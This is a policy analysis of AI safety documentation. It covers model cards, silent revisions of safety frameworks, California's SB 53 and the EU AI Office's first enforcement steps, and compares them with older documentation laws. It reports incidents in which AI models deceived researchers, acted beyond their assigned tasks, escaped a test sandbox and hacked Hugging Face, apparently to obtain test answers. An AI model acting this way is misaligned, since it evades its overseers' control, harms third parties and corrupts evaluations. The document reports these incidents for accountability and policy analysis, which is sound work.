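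The seven companies that signed first, in July 2023, averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6%. Wang and colleagues think the early signers more likely scored higher because their existing practices already suited the commitments than because they took their promises more seriously. No one measured what the companies were doing before they signed, so the study cannot show whether the promises changed anything.

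### Three late or missing cards in 2025

The White House commitments applied only to models more powerful than existing ones, and they left companies to decide which models qualified and when a model counted as released. Three launches in 2025 showed how much discretion this gave companies.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card and opened it to free users within days. Tulsee Doshi, who led product development for Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google considered the release "experimental" and wanted feedback before a full launch. She said the company had already tested the model for safety. Google published a six-page card in mid-April.

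OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers on 14 April 2025 and never published a system card for it. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model was "not a frontier model" and would not get a separate card. This was a better justification than Google's, because two days later OpenAI released o3, a more capable model, with a full card. But developers were going to build products on GPT-4.1, and a less capable model can still fail in ways they need to know about.

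xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, calling it the most intelligent model in the world, and published a card on 20 August, six weeks later. It gave no public reason for the delay. Dan Hendrycks, its safety adviser, said in the meantime that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but outsiders could not see the results. xAI had not signed the White House commitments. It had signed the Seoul commitments, which do not require a card for each model.

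Google and OpenAI each placed its model in a category that the company had defined itself and believed did not need a card. Neither argued that cards were useless. A law with a firm deadline would have made this harder. Under SB 53, a large developer that launched a model like Grok 4 without a report would have missed the deadline on launch day if the model exceeded the computing threshold. Google might have tried to rely on the exception for releases made mainly for evaluation, but it would have struggled to explain why evaluation required opening the model to every free user.

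### How the choice of checklist changes the ranking

By the end of 2025, xAI was close to the top of a different survey, *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025). Its automated system searches for public documents about a model and gives them to three language models. Each rates every topic as detailed, merely mentioned or absent, and the majority rating counts. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most developers scored below 60%. Companies lost the most points for their documentation of deceptive behaviour, false statements and child safety.

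xAI's position has at least two explanations. The Index team scored Grok 3, which was xAI's main model in May 2025. Mamirov and colleagues examined more recent documents, including the card for Grok 4.1, so xAI may really have improved. The weights also differ. The Index gives about a third of its points to training data, computing power and other ingredients of a model, which xAI hardly discloses. The Atlas gives 45% of its points to safety tests and critical risks, which xAI's newer cards do cover. For a question about safety documentation, the weighting in the Atlas is the more relevant of the two, but a language model judging whether a topic is "detailed" is a rather crude instrument.

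A legislature that required "complete" documentation would have to choose between such lists, and its choice would determine which companies looked careless. It would also have to impose a common format. Mamirov and colleagues examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, along with the documents for five leading models. They found 947 different section names, including 97 for information about how to use a model. A standard template would fix this inconsistency without any penalty or ban, so the inconsistency isn't much of an argument for a release condition. More than 90% of the Hugging Face cards described the model's architecture, and about 65% covered safety evaluation, often superficially.

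### Frameworks that change without a list of changes

Companies also revise their safety frameworks, and most readers will learn about a revision from the company's own announcement or changelog. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how much those readers would miss. Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, a commitment's scope, its threshold or how strongly it bound the company. For each material change, Zhu checked whether a reader could learn from the company's account that the specific commitment had changed, and in which direction.

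Eight of the revisions came with an account of what had changed, but these accounts did not describe 64% of the 392 material changes in those eight revisions. That figure includes changes where the company named the general topic but did not say what had happened to the commitment. If these count as announced, the figure falls to 30%, which is the fairer measure of what companies left out altogether. It is still high for documents that regulators treat as binding promises.

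One of Google DeepMind's thresholds had covered models that could speed up AI research substantially, for instance to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. The next version referred only to "historical rates", without a multiple or dates, which gave the company more room to decide whether a model had met the threshold. In its announcement, Google DeepMind said it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

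Across all twelve revisions, companies made 306 changes to existing commitments. In 230 of these (75%), they loosened the commitment by weakening it, removing it, or moving it to another document. This percentage makes the trend look worse than it was because it excludes the 173 new commitments companies added. With those included, just under half of all changes loosened a commitment. On the stricter count, companies failed to identify 70% of the commitments they weakened, compared with 52% of those they strengthened.

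xAI published no account of any of the four revisions that Zhu traced. Anthropic published a marked-up copy showing every edit for five of its seven revisions, which is the best practice in the sample. It did not do so for the largest, the rewrite of February 2026. That revision made 86 material changes, and Anthropic's explanation did not mention 27 of them even in general terms. One was the removal of a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

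These percentages are approximate. Claude, an AI model, did the first round of coding, Zhu settled the disputed cases, and nobody else coded the documents independently. The models' codes also differed fairly often on whether a company had fully or only partly announced a change. The finding about bad news looks more reliable than the exact rates, since it held in seven of the eight revisions with an account.

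SB 53 has not obviously helped. On the stricter count, companies left 60% of changes unidentified in the three revisions they completed before January 2026 and 67% in the five after. Eight revisions are too few to judge the law by, but a company can write the justification the law requires in a few paragraphs about its general thinking. Zhu proposes requiring a list of every material change and its direction. This would take companies very little work, because they already know what they edited.

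### Models that change after the card

A company can also adjust a model's safety filters or hidden instructions, or replace the model entirely, without changing the name customers use. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models through an API, the connection that other software uses to reach a model. It used 29 questions to assess whether outsiders can follow such changes. The companies scored 44.4% on average. Cohere and OpenAI scored highest, at about 62% each, and Meta scored 21.6%.

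Seven of the nine developers published numerical safety results, and six compared successive versions. But none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their questions was the one tested. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 reports tests of "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", which are names for families of models. Customers can request a version with a date in its name, but the card does not identify which one OpenAI tested. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months.

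Anthropic came closest to matching its published results to the model it released. In its card for Claude Opus 4.7, it said that it had run its evaluations on the final released version, and it gives its models fixed identifiers that customers can request. However, some of the scores for dangerous capabilities were the highest results from several internal versions. This is a cautious way to report danger, but it means that not every score describes the released model.

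Better version labeling is technically possible. Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, labels each version with a code computed from its contents. Anyone who writes down the code can check later whether the model has changed.

Abraham and Bucknall measured only disclosure, so they cannot say how often companies replaced a tested model with an untested one. One person did the scoring and a second checked the evidence. Still, their results expose a weakness in any rule that focuses on launch day, since a company could publish a complete and accurate card on time and change the product a week later. SB 53 largely lets the company decide whether such a change needs a new report.

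### Why a complete card can still be wrong

Researchers who score documents can establish that a card exists, when it appeared and which topics it covers, but they usually cannot establish that its claims are true. The misleading card from Larkfield, the invented company, would score well in most of these surveys. A scorer would not notice that Larkfield had counted refusals as wrong answers unless the card described the marking and the scorer read that part critically.

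Some indicators come closer to measuring accuracy. In the Index, a company earns a separate point for releasing the code and prompts that outsiders need to repeat its risk tests. This rewards companies for making their claims checkable, but someone still has to check them, and contracts can restrict that. According to Abraham and Bucknall, six of the nine companies have terms of service that restrict outside testing or could plausibly be read that way. Cohere, which had the highest percentage score in their survey, explicitly forbids using its service for benchmarking. A company can therefore score well on openness while its terms make it risky for outsiders to check its results.

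A low score also doesn't show that a developer skipped testing. Google and xAI both said they had tested their models before publishing any results, and that may well have been true, but a survey on launch day could record only that the model card was missing.

### Restraint that surveys do not count

Some companies publish unflattering information that no law requires. Anthropic's long cards describe its own models breaking rules. In its card for Grok 4.1, xAI corrected an error in its earlier reporting. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first time the company had put any model at that level. The rating committed OpenAI to stronger safeguards, but it also signalled to customers that the model was extraordinarily capable, so publishing it was not purely against the company's interest.

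Four weeks later, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision and said the model had fallen short on safety. In internal tests, the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks, according to press reports summarised in Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026).

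OpenAI's decision not to release the model is the best single piece of evidence for voluntary restraint. No authority had to approve the model, and SB 53 sets no minimum score for honesty, so OpenAI could probably have satisfied the law by releasing it with a card that described the problems. Surveys of published cards would miss this decision completely because an unreleased model has no card to score. They therefore undercount decisions to withhold a model, which are the most valuable use a company can make of its test results.

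The case has limits as evidence. A model that does not follow instructions and gives deceptive reports of its work is also a bad product, so OpenAI's commercial interests and its safety standards were roughly aligned. A model that worked well for paying customers and was dangerous only in the hands of a few would be a harder test. California and the EU could also both enforce their rules by then.

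On the day the cancellation became public, OpenAI also called for something close to an internal release condition. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for good results. Ideally the documents would be safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and admitted that such arguments would be hard to make as rigorous for AI as in those industries.

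By November, OpenAI had adopted a more modest version. *Managing frontier AI risk* explains that the company now requires one review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and another before public release. OpenAI's rule is stricter than SB 53 in requiring a review before internal use begins.

However, OpenAI runs these reviews itself and can end them. It may also have kept some of its practices out of regulators' reach. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how it meets SB 53 and the EU Code, and said that its older Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond the law. If the release reviews are not in the document that OpenAI publishes to comply with SB 53, California probably could not penalise the company for skipping one.

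## The first year of binding duties on frontier AI developers

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August. By early December, neither California nor the EU had publicly announced a penalty against a frontier developer, or a finding that one had broken its documentation duties. So far there have been accusations, investigations, lawsuits and official questions, most of them about OpenAI.

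| Matter | Who raised it | Claim | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February | The Midas Project, a non-profit | OpenAI released the model without safeguards that its framework required | Allegation; OpenAI denies it, and California declined to say whether it was investigating |
| Three releases, June to September | The Midas Project | OpenAI did not assign the risk tiers that its framework promised | Allegation; OpenAI says it complies with the law |
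| Attack on Hugging Face, July | California's Attorney General | OpenAI misled the public and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards | Investigation announced in September, lawsuit filed on 16 November, no reported ruling |
| AI agents acting without permission | Four advocacy groups | Five developers are breaking California's Unfair Competition Law | Complaint dated 12 November, no reported ruling |
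| Compliance and incidents in the EU | The European Commission | None so far | Requests for information in August and further questions by November, no published finding |

### GPT-5.3-Codex and an ambiguous rule

The first dispute under SB 53 began less than six weeks after the law took effect. In early February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as "High" for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, said that OpenAI had launched the model without safeguards that its own safety framework required. If so, OpenAI broke the law, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

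Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards on models with High cybersecurity risk, to stop the models themselves from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. In the system card, OpenAI described cybersecurity safeguards designed "to impede and disrupt threat actors", meaning people who might use the model for attacks. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have added the safeguards against misconduct by the model itself.

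OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. In its view, the extra safeguards apply only when High cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. The company said its tests and internal experts had not found this ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. It also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had used the system card to clarify what it meant.

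Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the criteria did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project said that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. It also doubted the claim about autonomy, because an earlier and less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

Autonomy is the weakest part of OpenAI's defence. The company has no definitive test for it and relies on substitute tests. OpenAI had treated similar uncertainty about cybersecurity as a reason for caution. But it took the absence of clear evidence on autonomy as a reason not to add safeguards, even though it wrote in the same card that the model could make "sustained, coherent progress across long horizons". OpenAI could fairly answer that finishing a long coding task is different from operating alone for weeks, and that assuming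 the worst about every ability would mean putting every safeguard on every model. But it is hard to see from outside why the company was more cautious about cybersecurity than about autonomy.

SB 53 also leaves open whether courts should interpret an unclear safety framework for or against the company that wrote it. Courts usually interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but they tend to interpret an unclear penal rule in favour of the accused. A safety framework resembles both, because the company writes the text and then faces a penalty for departing from it. If courts favour the company, developers have a reason to write vaguely, but if courts are strict, developers have a reason to promise less. The strict reading seems better on balance, since only the company can remove an ambiguity from its framework, and it can do so easily.

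A related problem is that a company may avoid even SB 53's modest duty to publish and justify material changes to its framework by describing a change as a clarification in a system card.

Before 2026, OpenAI could have ignored the complaint at no legal risk, but under the law it had to say that it was complying. The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. Ten months later, the public still does not know which reading of the framework the state accepts.

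### The missing risk tiers

The second complaint concerned the Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI had published in May. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the company said it would assess each new model in four risk categories: cyberattack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It would then assign the model a tier from one to three in each category, and each tier would come with particular safeguards.

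In September, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times. OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. It had not published a tier in any of the four categories for any of these releases, which left twelve tiers missing. If the Attorney General agreed, the maximum penalty would be $3 million at one violation per release, or $12 million at one per missing tier.

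OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer Frontier Governance Framework explained how its practices fit particular regulations. On this view, the newer document is closer to a guide for regulators than to a separate set of promises. That position is awkward because OpenAI published the document to comply with SB 53.

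The omission for cyberattack may be mostly a matter of labels, since OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical", the highest rating, under its Preparedness Framework, and readers could learn from this that the danger was serious. The omission for loss of control is a bigger gap. The Midas Project says that the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment of this risk, so readers would have neither a tier nor a substitute for one. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra within two months of disclosing that its models had escaped a test environment and attacked another company.

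OpenAI might argue that it assigned the tiers privately and never promised to publish them. That argument would only partly help, because SB 53 separately requires a published summary of catastrophic-risk assessments and counts loss of control as such a risk. Harmful manipulation fits the law's definition less easily, so OpenAI may have had more freedom to keep that tier private.

The September complaint is stronger than the February one because anyone can check whether a card contains a tier, without having to judge how autonomous the model is. But OpenAI is exposed to it only because its framework made a specific promise, and a vaguer framework would have given the Midas Project little to complain about.

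The delay also shows how much SB 53 relies on volunteers. A small non-profit made the public complaint about three months after the first release without tiers. An official comparing the framework with the card could have noticed the omission in an afternoon.

The company's policies may be quite different by the time an authority rules on either complaint. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was already rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August. OpenAI was also adding monitoring that increased its computing costs by about 20%, so a rewrite can accompany more protection as well as less, and SB 53 treats both cases alike.

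### What SB 53 missed in the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could hack. It switched off the safety filters that normally block cyberattacks and ran the models in an environment that was supposed to have no route to the open internet. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models escaped through a previously unknown flaw in the one service that fetched software from outside. They then broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own models.

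SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face to the state. Developers must report incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets. The state said the attack fell below the reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law also covers models that deceive their developer, except in evaluations designed to provoke the deception. KQED says this exception applies to the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI had designed the evaluation to measure hacking. The state's reading is still defensible, because the deception would also have had to materially increase catastrophic risk.

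A lower threshold would not have given the public much more information. Developers send incident reports to the state, normally within 15 days, and OpenAI itself disclosed the attack on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face announced the breach. A law also cannot make a company report an incident it has not noticed, and OpenAI learned of this one from the victim.

The duty to publish a transparency report did not help either, because OpenAI had not yet released one of the models in the attack. A release condition would have had the same gap. The confidential summaries of internal-use risk might have covered this period, but outsiders cannot see whether OpenAI mentioned tests of this kind.

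KQED also notes that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed failures to contain their models. This could mean that other developers had better security, or that they had not disclosed their failures. Judging companies by their published incidents would therefore discourage disclosure. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that after the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53.

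### California's investigation and lawsuit

State officials then used powers unrelated to safety documents. A coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. On 24 August, the Alabama Attorney General announced a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

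California opened a formal investigation in September and served its own subpoena on the 30th. The California Attorney General's office said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. That could include SB 53, but the office did not announce a separate case about either of the Midas Project's complaints.

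On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI. The title page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The omission may matter less than it seems, because the Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful" business practices and a plaintiff can use it to enforce other statutes. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI did not comply with its own internal policies, which is the kind of conduct SB 53 was meant to address.

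Bonta can ask for $2,500 per violation from each defendant under the Unfair Competition Law, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). He named two OpenAI entities and says the company lost control of its agents more than 80 times. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the penalty would be $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. A court could count violations very differently, and Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the suit is meant to force the company to change its practices.

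The allegation most relevant to documentation is Bonta's claim that OpenAI acknowledged those 80 incidents to his investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27. If that holds up, it would be the clearest evidence so far that investigators with legal powers can get a fuller account than a company publishes on its own.

This comparison calls for caution because both figures come from one side of a lawsuit and no court has tested them. The two counts may use different definitions or end on different dates. OpenAI had no general duty to publish every loss of control during testing, so a gap between the figures would not by itself prove that it broke SB 53, but it could support the claim that the company's public assurances were misleading.

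The subpoena did not quickly produce a full account. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had worked constructively with the Attorney General and had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack. He also said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI company had identified. That objection has some merit, since a company that investigates itself and publishes the results gives prosecutors more material to use than one that does neither.

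Private groups are trying a similar approach. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four organisations seek a court order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. The complaint lists incidents such as an attempt to hack a university library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. Only the Attorney General can collect penalties under SB 53, which may be why the private plaintiffs chose an older and broader law.

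### The AI Office's first questions

The AI Office began using its powers on 24 August, three weeks after it got them, by sending its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties to test models and reduce risks. He represents model providers and had found the Office very cooperative before August. He reads the requests as a sign that the Office now expects companies to have their documents ready.

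The Office also opened a complaint tool and a reporting channel for businesses that build on other companies' models. These could be valuable because a business that uses a model every day may notice that it doesn't behave as its documentation describes. California's law gives such businesses no comparable channel.

By November, the Commission had sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security afterwards. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. These questions are more useful than asking whether a card exists, because the answers would show whether a company revised its risk assessment after an incident contradicted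 it.

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models has 36 staff. That is a small team to review detailed reports, run tests and follow up incidents at several of the world's richest companies. Recruiting more experts may be difficult because AI companies and other public agencies hire them too. Among the people who wrote or advised on the Carnegie report on SB 53 by Ziosi and others, one has since moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, one to Anthropic and one to OpenAI.

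The Office's job is also harder with Meta, which has not signed the Code of Practice. Officials must first decide whether Meta's alternative is good enough, and they can't hold it to the Code's detailed list of contents. xAI signed only part of the Code, but this matters less here because that part includes the chapter on safety and security.

Outsiders cannot yet judge whether the European system produces more reliable documents, because the full Model Reports are confidential and the Commission has not published the answers to its questions. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three policy organisations point out that the most demanding duties still depend on what providers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to check those declarations, including the figures for computing power and the test results.

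### Safety documents for the main 2026 releases

In 2025, Google and xAI each published a card weeks late, and OpenAI left one out. The table shows five 2026 releases by OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Model | Developer | Release | Safety document | Published by release day? | Reported gap in the content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI | Early February | System card, 5 February | Yes | Safeguards against misconduct by the model (disputed) |
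| GPT-5.6 preview | OpenAI | June | System card | Not confirmed | Risk tiers |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI | July | System card | Not confirmed | Risk tiers |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Early September | System card | Not confirmed, but public by mid-September | Risk tiers |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | Early September | System card, 1 September | Apparently | None reported |

All of these releases had a card, and the argument in 2026 was mainly about what the cards left out. OpenAI also covered a less prominent model, GPT-6.1 Terra, in an addendum to an existing card, whereas it had published no card or addendum for GPT-4.1. This is what one would expect if a duty to publish affects the things that are easiest to check. Anyone can see on launch day that a card is missing, and a company can avoid the embarrassment and the fine by posting one.

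The improvement is weak evidence that SB 53 changed developers' behaviour, because OpenAI and Anthropic already published long cards for their most capable models in 2025. Google and xAI, which were late with theirs that year, would be a much better test, but the table does not cover them.

The attack on Hugging Face is another possible cause. After July, OpenAI had to reassure customers and answer investigators, so it had strong reasons to publish more whatever SB 53 required. These pressures also make it harder to see its September decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra as simple voluntary restraint. *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns* (Parks, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". That same month, California announced its investigation into models that had gone far beyond their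 authorisation. Releasing another one would have been reckless even for a company that cared only about its legal position.

Federal pressure increased at the same time. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* describes reports of a growing inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, and says companies were starting to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework set out by President Trump. A company that changed its documents that autumn could have been responding to California, the EU or the federal government.

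Anthropic had another reason to be candid, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors can sue companies that mislead them about serious risks, for sums that could easily exceed California's $1 million cap. In a filing dated 10 November, which the Irreplaceable Education Fund quotes, the company warned that a catastrophic AI incident might cause more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover.

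The models also changed, as OpenAI's rising cybersecurity ratings show. A company with a more dangerous model has more tests to run and more findings to explain, so its cards would probably have grown longer even without a new law. But longer cards are not necessarily more accurate, and if newer models are harder to monitor, even a careful developer could miss more of what they do.

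## Older documentation duties for AI: hiring tools, training data and medical devices

The laws on frontier models are barely a year old, but governments already required documentation for other kinds of AI. New York City has regulated automated hiring tools since July 2023, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed medical devices that use AI since the 1990s. California's law on training data took effect the same day as SB 53, but it requires companies to report facts about their data rather than judgments about danger.

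### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 allows employers to screen candidates with certain automated tools only if an independent auditor has tested each tool for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results. Employers must also tell candidates about the tool. The audit and posting requirements are close to a release condition, and the audit is an outside check that SB 53 lacks.

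The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If the tool passes 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 42 divided by 60, or 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) asked 155 students to look for these documents as a job seeker would. In October and November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes searching each of 391 employers' websites. Only 18 employers had posted an audit, and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

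The study does not show that about 95% of employers were breaking the law, because the law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgment. The city defines this as relying on the tool's score alone, giving the score more weight than any other factor, or using it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software and have different duties, depending on how they describe their hiring process. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies and doesn't have to tell anyone what it decided.

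An employer with no posted audit may have no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or may be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that break the law, because they do not know how many employers the law covers. The researchers wrote to employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One employer said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York, an effect of the law that a count of documents would miss.

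The audits that employers published looked suspiciously good. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, score below that. Several said clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the study began, though it may have stopped using the tool.

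Employers have a reason to withhold a bad audit. The city can fine them up to $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for one violation that lasts a year, but a published ratio of 0.6 could help rejected candidates win much more in a discrimination case. Wright and colleagues cannot prove that employers withheld bad results for this reason, but the auditors' accounts and the published ratios both suggest it.

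The sample is limited because it came mostly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, and the students searched about four months after the law took effect. But employers were still slow to publish after that. Gerchick et al. (2025) looked for every public audit and, by early November 2024, had found only 44 reports covering 116 audits.

City officials had limited means of learning more about the employers that stayed silent. According to Wright and colleagues, enforcement relies on complaints because the law does not let the responsible department open investigations or demand records on its own initiative. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the auditors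 made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, 75% never reached the responsible department, so a lack of complaints was poor evidence that employers were complying.

The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations. Although these are unproven, the gap is too large to be explained by differences of opinion. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

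New York requires an independent audit before an employer can use an automated hiring tool, but it still does not know how many employers need one. This is a serious warning about release conditions, mainly those that nobody enforces. A public register where every employer had to state whether it uses such a tool, and why the law does or does not apply, would have removed much of the uncertainty at little cost.

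### What companies published about their training data

California's AB 2013 requires developers to post a summary of their training data before they make a generative AI system available to the public in the state. The law applies to developers of any size and covers releases since January 2022. The summary must address twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, when the developer collected them, and whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information.

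*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines what three large developers posted when the law took effect. OpenAI named broad sources, such as public data, partner data, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Google posted one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube, and said its datasets "may include" copyrighted material. Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to address every topic. None of the three disclosures was specific enough for an author to learn whether a developer had used her book.

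The mandate got companies to publish, and even xAI posted a summary while it was suing to block the law. But compulsory disclosures can be about as vague as voluntary ones. OpenAI's list of sources is not much more informative than Meta's earlier, voluntary description of the data for Llama 2.

The legislature is partly to blame. As Shen and colleagues recount, the bill first required "a description" of the data. After objections about trade secrets and feasibility, lawmakers changed this to "a high-level summary" and allowed developers to give dataset sizes in general ranges. OpenAI and Google may have done roughly what the final text requires.

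The training-data summary that the EU's AI Act requires follows a standard template, unlike California's, so readers can compare companies' answers. Developers of free open-source models must publish it too, although they are exempt from some other documentation. It is too early to judge the results because the European Commission has been able to fine providers only since August 2026.

A template makes training summaries easier to compare but doesn't ensure that they are accurate. Food labels, which inspired some early proposals for AI documentation, have also been inaccurate. In 1994 the FDA tested a random sample of foods and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content, and it later gave up random checks. Training summaries are harder to check. A laboratory can measure the vitamin C in a carton of juice, but an outsider cannot reliably reconstruct a training set by questioning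 the finished model, because a model can learn from a text without ever repeating it. A regulator who wants to check a training summary therefore needs access to the developer's files.

### When silence is cheaper than disclosure

AB 2013 contains no penalty of its own. The state would probably enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law, which caps penalties at $2,500 per violation. Private plaintiffs can sue only if the missing disclosure cost them money, and they cannot collect penalties. California's Justice Department has asked for money to monitor compliance, so the state appears to plan some enforcement.

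Shen and colleagues argue that a developer may rationally prefer to break such a law, because an honest summary could show copyright owners whom to sue, and the damages could far exceed the penalty for publishing nothing. Under US copyright law, a court can award up to $150,000 for each work that a defendant wilfully infringed, so 100 books could cost $15 million. xAI faces this risk. Two publishers and a group of authors have sued the companies behind its Grok model, alleging that they trained it on pirated books, according to Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books*.

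The large developers all posted something, so the argument is sound but incomplete. They could publish a statement too general to help a plaintiff, which was a better option than breaking the law. Google's statement that its data "may include" copyrighted works covers almost any possibility. Food companies did something similar after the US required labels to declare sesame as an allergen. More products listed it, because a company is less likely to be penalized for declaring sesame than for leaving it out.

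Staying silent about training data also protects a developer less than the argument implies. Copyright owners can sue without a summary and then obtain internal records through the court process. A vague summary mostly protects a developer from people who do not yet suspect that it used their work.

### xAI's challenge to compelled disclosure

xAI sued California in the last days of 2025. It called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company argues that the law takes its property without compensation, is too vague to follow, and violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak.

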